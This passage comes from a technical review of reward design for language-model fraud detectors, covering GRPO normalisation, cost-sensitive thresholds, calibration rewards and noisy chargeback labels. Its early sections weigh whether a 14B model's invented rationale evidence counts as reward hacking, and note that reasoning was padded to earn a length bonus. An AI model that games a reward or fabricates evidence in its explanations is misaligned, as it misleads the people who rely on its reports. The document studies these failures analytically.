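A program computes the reward by comparing one word with the label and checking for the tags. It ignores the content of the rationale, so a persuasive rationale gets the same reward as a clumsy one. Reward hacking also requires the measured reward to rise without the model doing the task better, but the 14B model's F1 on unseen orders doubled. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates a proper test: it trains a language model on a digit-translation task with a hint that the model can copy, and uses known correct answers to separate gains in reward from gains in correctness. Held-out labels allow the same check on the verdicts in Lin and colleagues' work, where reward and correctness rose together.

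Lin and colleagues present readable explanations as a main advantage of language models over conventional classifiers. If the task includes giving a truthful rationale, then the term fits in a broader sense, because the reward rose while the model got worse at part of the task. But that would show only that the reward left something out, not that inventing evidence helped the model to earn it.

At least three other explanations are possible:

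- **Unpenalised drift.** Since training reinforces accurate and made-up evidence equally when the verdict is right, the share of false statements can wander. The training objective that Lin and colleagues print has no KL term, so nothing in it holds the wording close to the original model's.
- **Forgetting.** In their discussion, Lin and colleagues themselves suggest that intense training on a narrow task may have overwritten abilities that kept the larger model factual. This needs no motive to persuade anyone.
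- **Useful falsehoods.** A false statement might help the model to reach the right verdict, in which case training would favour it.

Their one published example of a failed 14B rationale fits any of the three. The order shows an email address first seen 1,960 days earlier. The model quotes the number correctly but calls it "highly unusual" and concludes that the address has never been used before. The experts' list in the compressed prompt includes a long email history as a reassuring sign. The model may have misread the field, or older addresses may really have been more common among the fraudulent training orders, so that the model learned to count them as a warning sign and then produced a bad reason for it. The rationale also includes the unpersuasive claim that a customer listed as aged 65 to 69 has a younger person's name.

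A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could sample many rollouts per order from a partly trained 14B model, have a judge mark each rationale as accurate or inaccurate, and compare the two groups' rewards within each order. If inaccurate rationales received higher rewards, training was selecting for them. If the rewards were the same, drift or forgetting would be more likely, and adding a KL term would be a sensible first remedy.

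The size of the fall is uncertain because it was measured with one judge and one training run. Length is unlikely to explain it, because the 14B model wrote less than the 8B model (an average of 371 tokens, against 447) and so had fewer chances to make mistakes. The fall did not show up in the F1 score. Lin and colleagues had decided against rewarding individual reasoning steps because they had reliable labels only for outcomes and because models can exploit partial credit. They now suggest adding a reward for factual accuracy, perhaps with automated fact-checking, but have not tested one.

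### Phone calls

*SAFE-QAQ* uses TeleAntiFraud-28k, which contains 28,511 pairs of call audio and text. For each call, the detector names the everyday setting (such as a food order or taxi booking), decides whether the call is fraudulent, and picks the type of fraud. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), a later paper on phone scams, describes this work as part of a recent shift to models that process audio directly, after years of systems built on acoustic measurements or transcripts.

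*SAFE-QAQ* avoids a neural reward model, meaning one fitted to data, on the grounds that training one is complex and that adapting a general-purpose one to a specific field takes a lot of data and computing power. A rule needs only a correct answer to check against. This is a reasonable practical argument, but the study did not train a learned reward model for comparison, so it does not show which would have worked better.

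The reward has three terms:

$$R = 5\,R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + \gamma R_{\text{depth}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right tags. $R_{\text{depth}}$ rewards longer reasoning and grows with the logarithm of the length, up to 200 tokens. The multiplier $\gamma$ is 1 for models trained without supervised fine-tuning and 0 for the rest.

The headline models all start from a fine-tuned model, so by this definition the length bonus was off during their RL training. Their long reasoning came from the earlier fine-tuning on written examples, although the paper presents its rewards as the source of "slow thinking". In the headline run, RL shortened the average reasoning by 49%, to 206 tokens.

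In a separate comparison, the model wrote an average of 31 tokens of reasoning without fine-tuning or the bonus. With the bonus it wrote 213, just past the length at which the bonus stops increasing. Its fraud score rose from 85.7 to 87.0, but its score for naming the type of fraud fell from 82.9 to 81.9. Since seven times as much text brought only a small, uneven improvement, most of the added words probably served only to earn the bonus.

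The fraud F1 that rose from 84.78 to 90.20 is an average of the F1 for fraudulent calls and the F1 for honest calls, weighted by the number of each. It can't be compared with Lin and colleagues' 0.36, which covers only the fraud class. A coin toss gets a weighted F1 of at least 50 whatever the mix of calls, but six of the eleven general-purpose models in the comparison scored below 50 on fraud, and GPT-4o scored exactly 50. One of the six scored 0.00 on naming the setting, which suggests that some answers failed on format. The fine-tuned starting model is therefore the fairer baseline, and the gain over it is 5.4 points.

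The 5.4-point difference may not be reliable, because scores can vary widely with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. When the team varied it, the fraud score of a model without fine-tuning went from 72.9 to 88.7 to 78.1. They ran this search on a subset of the benchmark that they also use to report results, so the chosen setting may be slightly overfitted to the test data. A model that starts from fine-tuning may be less sensitive to the learning rate, but repeated runs would be needed to know.

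Two further stages shortened the reasoning. The team first sampled 16 answers per call and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one for each. They then ran RL again with a penalty for reasoning over 200 tokens. The penalty ranges from about 1.7 points within the limit to a maximum of 5, so length can change the reward by at most 3.3 points. A correct answer earns 5 points, so a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one. Reasoning fell to 104 tokens and the median response time fell from 1.24 to 0.92 seconds, while the score on fraud dropped by 0.6 points.

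The highest fraud score in the paper, 91.4, came from a model that went through these stages without the initial fine-tuning on written rationales. It was slightly worse on average across the three tasks, and a judge rated its reasoning lower. Expert-style examples may not be necessary for the fraud verdict alone.

RL raised the judge's rating of the reasoning from 6.4 to 8.1 out of 15, but some of that rise reflects better verdicts, because the judge had instructions to mark down any reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion. The judge also received a reference answer and reference reasoning but no recording of the call, so it had little chance of detecting an invented detail such as a nervous tone of voice. *SAFE-QAQ* reports no test like the one that revealed the 14B model's fault, so it is unknown whether its detectors have the same fault.

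### Deciding before the call ends

A warning is most useful while the victim is still on the line. The real-time variant receives the call in progressively longer pieces and labels each moment as early, late or final. An additional reward term adds points for naming the phase correctly and subtracts points for failing to decide at the end. This term has a weight of 5, the same as accuracy.

| | Best full-call model | Real-time variant |
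|---|---|---|
| Average audio used | 48.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Average turns used | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Fraud, weighted F1 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| Setting, weighted F1 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| Type of fraud, weighted F1 | 88.2 | 77.6 |

The real-time variant scores almost as high on the fraud verdict but more than 10 points lower on the type of fraud. This is a good tradeoff for a system meant to interrupt scams.

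The result is also surprising because *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* describes fraud evidence as developing over a conversation, yet here the last 39 seconds of a typical call added less than a point. Scammers in this collection may reveal themselves in their opening words. Alternatively, the fraudulent recordings may differ from the honest ones in some way unrelated to fraud, such as sound quality or a stock greeting. Training a simple classifier on only the first turn would help show which explanation is right. The paper acknowledges that its experiments rest on a single data set, the only open one suitable for training such models.

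The phase reward also has a practical difficulty, because in training "early" means the first half of the turns. That is easy to compute for a finished recording, but on a live call the detector has to guess how many turns remain.

*SAFE-QAQ* reports that its system now processes over 70,000 calls a day, but gives no error rates from that use. Gabani surveys language-model classifiers of this kind, including Lin and colleagues' card-fraud models, and concludes that the published results support starting with offline scoring or a second look at selected cases.

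### Other detectors

Few other fraud detectors are trained this way. Many papers combine reinforcement learning, language models and fraud, but the reward usually trains something else.

In phishing detection, *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) uses the accuracy of the final classification as its reward. Several language-model agents examine an email's text, links and technical data. RL adjusts how much weight each agent's output gets but does not change the language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Phishing Detection with Transformer-Based Semantic Features* (2025) trains a small decision-maker that receives numerical features from a language model and writes no rationale.

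*UniDetect* (2026), which looks for fraudulent cryptocurrency accounts, comes closer. It trains a language model with RL, but the model only summarizes each account's transactions, and a separate classifier gives the verdict. The reward is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the classifier's loss. Apart from two smaller terms in the loss, this equals the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The summary's content therefore affects the reward directly, unlike in Lin and colleagues' study. The reward still measures how useful the summary is to the classifier, not whether it is true, so a false statement that pointed to the right label would also raise it.

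Work on money laundering offers even less evidence. *JevRisk* (2026) lists the uses of language models in this area: drafting reports of suspicious activity, labelling the risk of cryptocurrency flows, and screening transactions without special training. *TransXion* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to create suspicious transactions for a test set rather than detect them, with a detector's results as the reward.

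The nearest parallel outside fraud is *Minerva* (2026), which trains language models to label reports of cyberattacks. It also uses rules instead of a learned reward model, but its rules give partial credit. An answer earns some credit if it names the right family of attack technique but the wrong variant, and a list of countermeasures earns more the more it overlaps with the correct list. A fraud detector could use the same idea for the type of scam, since naming a closely related type is more useful than naming an unrelated one. A yes-or-no verdict can't be partly correct, so a more refined rule for it can only change the penalty for each kind of error.

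## How should a reward weigh missed fraud against false alarms?

An accuracy reward treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad. Most banks would consider a missed fraud worse, because the whole payment can be lost, while a false alarm usually delays a sale and annoys a customer. Giving the detector a larger reward for catching fraud may have no effect with GRPO, but the mix of cases in the training set does affect the balance between the two errors, even when a team chose that mix for another reason.

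### From costs to a threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how the costs of the two errors determine when to flag a case. Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a fraud and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the payment costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, and letting it through costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

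$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed fraud and a false alarm are equally bad, it makes sense to flag a payment when the probability of fraud is above 50%. If a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, so it makes sense to flag some payments that are probably honest.

The costs can also depend on the amount. In Elkan's example, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent card payment, since this may prevent further fraud, and loses 20 dollars by refusing an honest one. Approving a fraudulent payment of $x$ dollars loses all of it, and approving an honest one earns 2%. Setting the expected results of refusing and approving equal gives a threshold of $(20+0.02x)/(40+1.02x)$:

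| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 40.2% |
| 100 dollars | 15.5% |
| 1,000 dollars | 3.8% |
| 10,000 dollars | 2.1% |

Each cost in the formula is the difference between the results of the wrong decision and the right one, which is easy to overlook when writing a reward. Suppose a designer thinks a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and sets the reward at −10 for a missed fraud, −1 for a false alarm and +1 for any correct verdict. The difference is 11 for a fraudulent case and 2 for an honest one, so the reward treats a missed fraud as only 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan recommends recording every outcome as a gain or loss from the same baseline, which makes such mistakes easier to notice.

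### The price hidden in a balanced training set

Lin and colleagues balanced their training set so that the detector could not earn a high reward by always answering "legitimate". This also determined how much reward the detector lost by missing fraud.

Under an accuracy reward, the best policy is to flag an order when it is more likely than not to be fraudulent, judged by the proportions in the training set. But fraud was far more common in that set than in the test set, where the proportions are close to those of live orders. An order with a 50% chance of being fraudulent in training therefore has a much lower chance in practice. Elkan proves a general formula for this conversion, which is simplest in terms of odds, $p/(1-p)$:

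$$\text{live odds}=\text{training odds}\times\frac{480/4520}{2314/2586}$$

The fraction on the right is the ratio of fraudulent to honest orders in the test set divided by the same ratio in the training set, or about 0.119. A 50% probability means odds of 1, so the live odds are 0.119, a probability of 10.6%. A detector that learned the best policy for its training set would flag live orders above that probability. By the cost formula, this is equivalent to counting one missed fraud as 8.4 false alarms.

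The calculation assumes that fraudulent and honest orders each look the same in both periods and that only their proportions differ. It also describes the policy the reward favours, which the detector may not have fully learned.

Lin and colleagues do not mention this weighting. They describe the two costs as "symmetric", but their main measure, F1, implies a different ratio. F1 equals twice the number of frauds caught, divided by the number of orders flagged plus the total number of frauds. Flagging one more order with fraud probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. At their best F1 of 0.36, the threshold is 18%, and a missed fraud counts as about 4.6 false alarms. The stated costs, the training set and F1 therefore imply ratios of 1, 8.4 and 4.6 false alarms per missed fraud.

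These differences affect whether the detector is worth using. On the test set, the trained 8B model caught 204 of 480 frauds and raised 451 false alarms. It therefore reduces total cost, compared with flagging nothing, only if a missed fraud costs more than 451/204 ≈ 2.2 false alarms. If a missed fraud costs more than about 14.7 false alarms, flagging every order would be cheaper than using the model. The relative cost also changes the ranking of the three models. The 14B model has the lowest F1, but it has the lowest total cost if a missed fraud costs more than about 7 false alarms.

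The implicit weight on a missed fraud also depends on how common fraud is in deployment. If fraud fell to 1% of orders, one missed fraud would count as much as about 89 false alarms, even with the same model and reward.

### Why class weights vanish under GRPO

Instead of adjusting the data, a team might multiply the reward on fraudulent cases by a class weight, say 8.4. All rollouts in a group answer the same case and share its label, so the weight applies to every one of them. It then cancels for the same reason as the weight that Lin and colleagues put on accuracy. For any positive weight $w$,

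$$\frac{w\,r_i-\operatorname{mean}(w\,r)}{\operatorname{std}(w\,r)}=\frac{w\,\big(r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)\big)}{w\,\operatorname{std}(r)}=A_i$$

Penalties cancel in the same way. If a share $k$ of the rollouts is right, and every right verdict earns one amount and every wrong verdict a smaller one, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{1-k}}$$

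A penalty of 10 for missing a fraud trains the detector exactly as a penalty of 1 would, and multiplying the reward by the value of the payment also has no effect. The same is true of GSPO, which Lin and colleagues used.

The threshold therefore stays at 50% of the training mix. Suppose a fraudulent and an honest order look identical to the detector, and five of eight rollouts on each output "fraud". On the fraudulent order, the "fraud" rollouts get +0.77 and the others get −1.29. On the honest order, they get −0.77 and +1.29. The two updates cancel, so the detector learns to output whichever label is more common among such look-alikes. Elkan notes that multiplying a whole cost table by one constant never changes the best decision, but GRPO in effect rescales the fraud costs and the honest costs by different constants, which does change it.

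The class weight cancels exactly only when rewards within a group differ solely because of the verdict. Suppose the reward also includes a rubric score that varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the verdict. In the example above, the verdict then accounts for 85% of the variance in reward without the class weight and 99.8% with it. As a side effect, the weight makes the rubric matter less on fraudulent cases, but it doesn't make those cases count for much more overall.

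With a third verdict, such as "send to a human reviewer", GRPO also preserves the relative spacing of the three different rewards, so it still matters whether referring a fraud is rewarded nearly as well as flagging it or nearly as poorly as missing it. The overall weight of fraudulent cases against honest ones still cancels out.

Several changes do make missed fraud count for more:

- **Change the mix of cases.** At the test base rate, Lin and colleagues' 2,314 fraudulent orders would come with about 21,790 honest ones. To make a missed fraud count as $R$ false alarms, Elkan's theorem says to keep 21,790/$R$ honest orders, which is 4,358 for a price of 5 and about 1,090 for a price of 20. The orders to keep should be chosen at random, or the sample may misrepresent honest customers.
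- **Weight the loss.** The team can multiply each advantage by the class weight after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. On average this resembles showing the detector more fraudulent cases, and it discards no data, but large weights let a few cases dominate an update.
- **Drop the division.** If the advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean, a weight of 8.4 changes +0.375 and −0.625 to +3.15 and −5.25. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch also keeps the ratio between classes.

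A team should use only one of these, or work out their combined effect. The penalties of −10 and −1 in the earlier example make a missed fraud count 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. On Lin and colleagues' training mix, without the division, that ratio would be 5.5 × 8.4 ≈ 46.

None of these changes helps when every rollout misses a fraud, because the advantages are all zero and weighting them leaves them at zero. Using more rollouts per case makes it more likely that at least one is right. If the detector flags a particular fraud 2% of the time, the chance of at least one correct verdict is 15% with eight rollouts and 73% with 64.

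### Precision as a reward at eBay

A business may find it easier to name the precision it needs than the cost of each error. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* turns such a requirement into a reward. Let TP be the dollar value of the fraud that the system blocks and FP the dollar value of the honest payments that it blocks. Requiring a precision above $\alpha$ means

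$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP}>\alpha$$

Multiplying both sides by $TP+FP$ and collecting terms gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,TP-\alpha\,FP>0$$

The eBay team uses the left-hand side as the reward. Blocking a payment with fraud probability $p$ raises this reward on average when $p(1-\alpha)>(1-p)\alpha$, which simplifies to $p>\alpha$. The required precision $\alpha$ is therefore also Elkan's threshold.

This makes the reward stricter than the requirement. For example, suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and there are 200 payments of equal value, 100 each with a 90% chance of fraud and 100 each with a 30% chance. Blocking all 200 would give a precision of 60%, which meets the requirement, and would catch more fraud than blocking only the first 100. But the reward is higher for blocking only the first 100, because each of the others has less than a 50% chance of being fraud. A team that wants to catch as much fraud as possible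 at a given average precision should set $\alpha$ in the reward lower than the precision it needs.

Counting in dollars also differs from Elkan's example because it treats a blocked honest sale as a loss of its full value, while Elkan's bank loses a fixed 20 dollars plus a 2% margin. The penalties for missed fraud and false alarms then both grow in proportion to the payment, so the threshold is the same for 10 dollars as for 10,000.

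This reward trains a small neural network, not a language model. The network takes scores from eBay's existing fraud models and an indicator of the payment stage, and outputs the probability of blocking. It acts before and after the card issuer's own check, and eBay requires higher precision at the later checkpoint. The team trained it with REINFORCE, an older method that does not standardise rewards within groups of attempts at the same case. The factors $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ therefore keep their effect, whereas GRPO's standardisation would cancel them.

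Language models come in as the authors of better rewards. Mixtral-8x7B, LLaMa-3-8B and Gemma-7B each wrote about ten candidate reward functions per round for about 60 rounds, and after each round received the results of networks trained on them. In one version the model saw reward functions written by people, and in the other only a description of the task. The table shows dollar precision on two weeks of payments, with ranges covering the three language models:

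| Recall | Existing score, first checkpoint only | Human-written reward | Model-written, no examples | Model-written, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.7–73.3% | 73.4–73.7% |
| 85% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.4–69.6% | 69.9–71.7% |
| 90% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 53.7–57.4% | 55.9–58.0% |

The existing score is a weak baseline because it uses only the first checkpoint, while the trained networks use both. The human-written reward is a better comparison, and the model-written rewards beat it in all but one case. Their lead is 3 to 4 points at 80% recall, but at most 2.3 at 90%. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the two weeks contain only 825 frauds and the search used precision on test data as feedback. The networks also stayed ahead of the existing score on a separate six-month test with 7,834 frauds. This is stronger evidence that the networks work, but not that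 model-written rewards beat human-written ones.

One published reward function, which Mixtral wrote without examples, shows why people should read such code. Mixtral's instructions were to increase the dollar value of correct decisions. The function multiplies its main terms by the payment's value, but its last line divides the total by the same value. As a result, apart from a tiny penalty for blocking small payments, a $5 fraud counts as much as a $5,000 one.

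Another function, which Mixtral wrote after seeing human examples, penalises false alarms so lightly that, taking each checkpoint alone, blocking a payment has a higher expected reward than approving it whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.5% at the first checkpoint or 0.2% at the second. eBay wanted the reverse, with stricter precision later. The reported results can still be good because the team chose the blocking thresholds afterwards, to reach each level of recall. The reward had to teach the network to rank payments well, but its penalties did not determine how many payments eBay would block.

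### Why the scores pile up at 0 and 1

Elkan, too, recommends choosing a threshold after training. He argues that changing the mix of cases has little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and that it is better to train on the data as they are and compare the estimated probability with the cost threshold. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, however, thresholding is the best approach, given enough data, only if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it cannot, weighting the training loss by cost works better, because the best fit then depends on which errors matter most.

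A detector trained on an accuracy reward often has no useful probability to threshold. Consider a set of look-alike orders, a share $p$ of them fraudulent, on which the detector says "fraud" with probability $q$. Its expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,q$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the reward is highest at $q=1$ if $p is even slightly above one half, and at $q=0$ if $p$ is slightly below. Training therefore pushes an order with a 55% chance of fraud towards the same score as one with a 99% chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the label instead has its smallest loss when $q=p$, so it favours a score that reflects the risk.

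The rationale adds to the problem because it usually determines the verdict before the detector writes it. The probability of the verdict word is then close to 0 or 1, even when another rationale would have led to the opposite answer.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models at Meta that decide whether posts and accounts break the platform's rules. They tried two remedies and measured them mainly by recall at 90% precision, which is the share of violations a model catches when its threshold is set so that 90% of its alarms are right.

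One remedy is to sample several rationales for the same case and average the resulting probabilities. If three of four rationales lead to "violation", the case gets a score near 0.75 instead of 0 or 1. On one task, using four rationales raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over the model's most likely response, and more rationales brought no further gain. Sampling a single rationale with some randomness had already raised it by 0.03, so averaging added only about 0.02. A small gain makes sense because averaging cannot help when training has made every rationale reach the same conclusion. Averaging also multiplies the computation needed for each decision, which matters for live payments.

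In their other remedy, which they call reflection, the model follows its reasoning with a first decision, answers some narrower questions, such as whether the content includes a web link, and then gives a final decision. On another task, Liu and colleagues found that scores obtained this way raised the same model's recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, rose less, from 0.77 to 0.89.

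The difference between those two gains suggests that the earlier problem was nearly tied scores. A model with an area of 0.77 has learned a lot about which cases are violations. But if it gives hundreds of cases a score of almost exactly 1, no threshold can separate the safest alarms from the doubtful ones, and recall at 90% precision can be close to zero. Reflection may have helped mostly by breaking these ties, though the narrower questions may also have helped the model find evidence it had missed. The result comes from one moderation task, so a fraud team would need to test it on its own cases.

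### Rewarding accurate confidence

Both remedies try to recover a graded score after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead change the reward so that the model learns to give one. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. A correct answer scores 1 at full confidence and 0.75 at a confidence of 0.5, while a wrong answer scores −1 and −0.25 respectively. Claiming certainty therefore risks a larger penalty, whereas under the ByteDance reward it carried no risk.

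If the answer is correct with probability $s$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $s-s(1-q)^2-(1-s)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(s-q)$, so the reward is highest at $q=s$, where it equals $s^2$. Since $s^2$ increases with $s$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, favours accurate confidence, but it has no lower limit, and Damani and colleagues show that adding it to the correctness reward can favour wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A fraud detector choosing between "fraud" and "legitimate" could exploit this by writing "unclear", which matches no label and is therefore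 always wrong. Under the Brier reward, "unclear" would still earn 0, but the likelier of the two verdicts, given with accurate confidence, would earn at least 0.25 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others. The table compares the result with ordinary training on correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ranking is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

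| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model's stated confidence became useful with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still too large for decisions that depend on a 4% threshold. Because fraud patterns change constantly, this weaker result may better predict performance in live use. A separate classifier trained to predict whether each answer was right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but it requires a second large model.

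GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undermine this reward, just as it removes class weights. Suppose 70% of a set of look-alike orders are fraudulent, and every rollout says "fraud" with a confidence near 0.7. A small increase in confidence raises the reward on each fraudulent order at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and lowers it on each honest order at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. These effects balance across the set (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4), so confidence should stay at 0.7. But the standard deviation in each order's group of rollouts is proportional to that order's rate, so dividing by it makes the two effects equal in size. The fraudulent orders then outweigh the honest ones by 70 to 30, and confidence drifts towards 1.

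Groups with mixed verdicts behave differently, because the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. Damani and colleagues achieved good calibration with a modified GRPO, so the problem is avoidable. For a fraud team using a Brier reward, the safest course is to skip dividing by the standard deviation and to check calibration on held-out cases.

Their experiments cover question answering and mathematics, not fraud. A fraud version could be even simpler. The detector would output a probability of fraud, and the reward would be 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the label. The team would then train for an accurate probability and weigh missed fraud against false alarms when setting the threshold for flagging a case.

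If the training set is balanced, the detector's stated probabilities need converting before use. On Lin and colleagues' mix, a well-calibrated 50% corresponds to 10.6% on live orders, and 90% corresponds to about 52%. With Elkan's costs, a bank should approve a 100-dollar payment that the detector rates at 50%, because 10.6% is below the 15.5% threshold for refusing it. The bank should refuse a 1,000-dollar payment with the same rating, because the threshold for that amount is 3.8%.

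## What if the fraud label is late, missing or wrong?

A detector trained on an accuracy reward learns to predict the label, and most fraud labels begin with a complaint. The bank records a payment as fraud if a customer disputes it and as legitimate otherwise. But customers may complain late, by mistake or not at all, and they can't dispute a payment that the bank blocked.

### Where labels come from

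Cardholders need time to notice and dispute a strange charge, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains for online shopping. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that on a real card system, only 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of their first fraud, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), confirming a suspected problem with a deployed model can take six months or more.

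A database usually records "no chargeback so far" as legitimate, so fraud is mislabelled until the chargeback arrives. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes flagged accounts that were not yet on a platform's list of known fraudsters. The platform later banned many of these accounts in other fraud cases, but precision measured on the day of the flag would have counted them as false alarms.

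Human reviewers can give a label within minutes or hours, but *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) warns that their decisions may be less reliable than chargebacks.

Some fraud never gets a label. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021), a study of mobile payments, notes that companies treat chargebacks as the true record of fraud because those are the cases they have to pay for, even though some victims never report the fraud. Scam victims may also stay silent because they feel embarrassed or still believe the scammer's story.

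The opposite error occurs when customers dispute purchases they really made. They may not recognise the merchant's name on a statement, may have forgotten a subscription, or may just want their money back.

### What the detector learns from wrong labels

Suppose a bank approves 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Victims don't report 20 of the frauds, and customers dispute 50 genuine payments. (These numbers are invented.)

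| | Label: fraud | Label: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really genuine | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

Only 0.7% of all labels are wrong, but 50 of the 130 fraud labels (38%) are. A detector that judged every payment correctly would appear to have 80% precision and 62% recall. It would also receive less reward than a detector that reproduced the bank's mistakes.

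Balancing the training set raises the share of wrong labels. If the team keeps all 130 payments labelled as fraud and picks 130 of the others at random, about 19% of the labels in the balanced set are wrong. A bank's records can therefore have a low overall error rate while the training set has a high one. Lin and colleagues balanced their orders in a similar way.

The effect on the detector depends on whether the label errors follow a pattern. First suppose they are spread evenly, so every fraud has an 80% chance of being reported and every genuine payment has a 0.5% chance of being disputed. If a share $p$ of a group of similar-looking payments is fraudulent, the share labelled as fraud is $0.8p+0.005(1-p)$. On the original mix, the accuracy reward favours the verdict "fraud" when this labelled share exceeds one half. That requires $p$ to be above 62%, instead of 50% with correct labels,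 so the detector misses somewhat more fraud. Multiplying the loss on payments labelled as fraud by about 1.5 would restore the 50% threshold.

Now suppose the errors are concentrated in two groups. All 50 disputes come from a group of 80 genuine subscription renewals, and all 20 unreported frauds come from a group of 25 payments to callers pretending to be the bank. Flagging every renewal and approving every scam would match 70 of these 105 labels, while the correct verdicts would match only 35. The accuracy reward would therefore be twice as high for getting both groups wrong. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

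### Experiments with noisy rewards

No published experiment has measured how label errors affect a fraud detector trained by reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, programming and similar tasks.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the reward is sometimes wrong. Let $a$ be the chance that a right answer earns the reward, $b$ the chance that a wrong answer does, and $J=a-b$. Under GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

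$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, the model moves towards right answers. If it is negative, the model moves towards wrong ones. According to the analysis, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up as long as $J$ stays positive. At $J=0.5$, training takes roughly twice as long. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial errors in the reward, accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$.

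An average $J$ can hide problems in the groups that matter most. Across the 10,000 payments in the example, $J$ is about 0.99, but among the 25 scams it is −0.6, because the right verdict earns the reward 20% of the time and the wrong verdict 80% of the time. Training would make the detector worse at recognising these scams while its overall results looked excellent.

A wrong label also differs from random errors in the reward because it stays the same. If a fraud is labeled "legitimate", all eight rollouts are scored against that label, and so is every later rollout on that case. Only similar cases with correct labels can teach the detector to flag that kind of fraud.

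Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of training on fixed wrong answers. Earlier work had reported that models improved almost as much from entirely wrong mathematics answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong answers were correct. After removing the mislabelled answers, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared it with the same model trained on clean data. Accuracy was 1.5% lower when 10% of the answers were wrong and 9.8% lower when all were wrong. Training on entirely wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the right format.

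They also tested natural mistakes, which are closer to the errors a bank would make. They took 600 questions about databases from a public training set and corrected the 372 that had errors. Across five models, training on the original questions gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set. This is the best evidence that label quality is worth paying for, although the original set's 62% error rate is higher than most banks should expect.

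#### Wrong labels that the model can produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, help to explain why some studies find label noise harmless. They call a wrong label inactive if the model would never produce it as an answer. Every rollout then gets zero reward, so the only harm is a wasted training case. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes produces it, so training reinforces it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 mathematics problems. Before this training, its average score across six tests was 24.8.

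| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% active noise, the trained model was worse than the untrained one. With inactive noise, it kept a large part of its gain.

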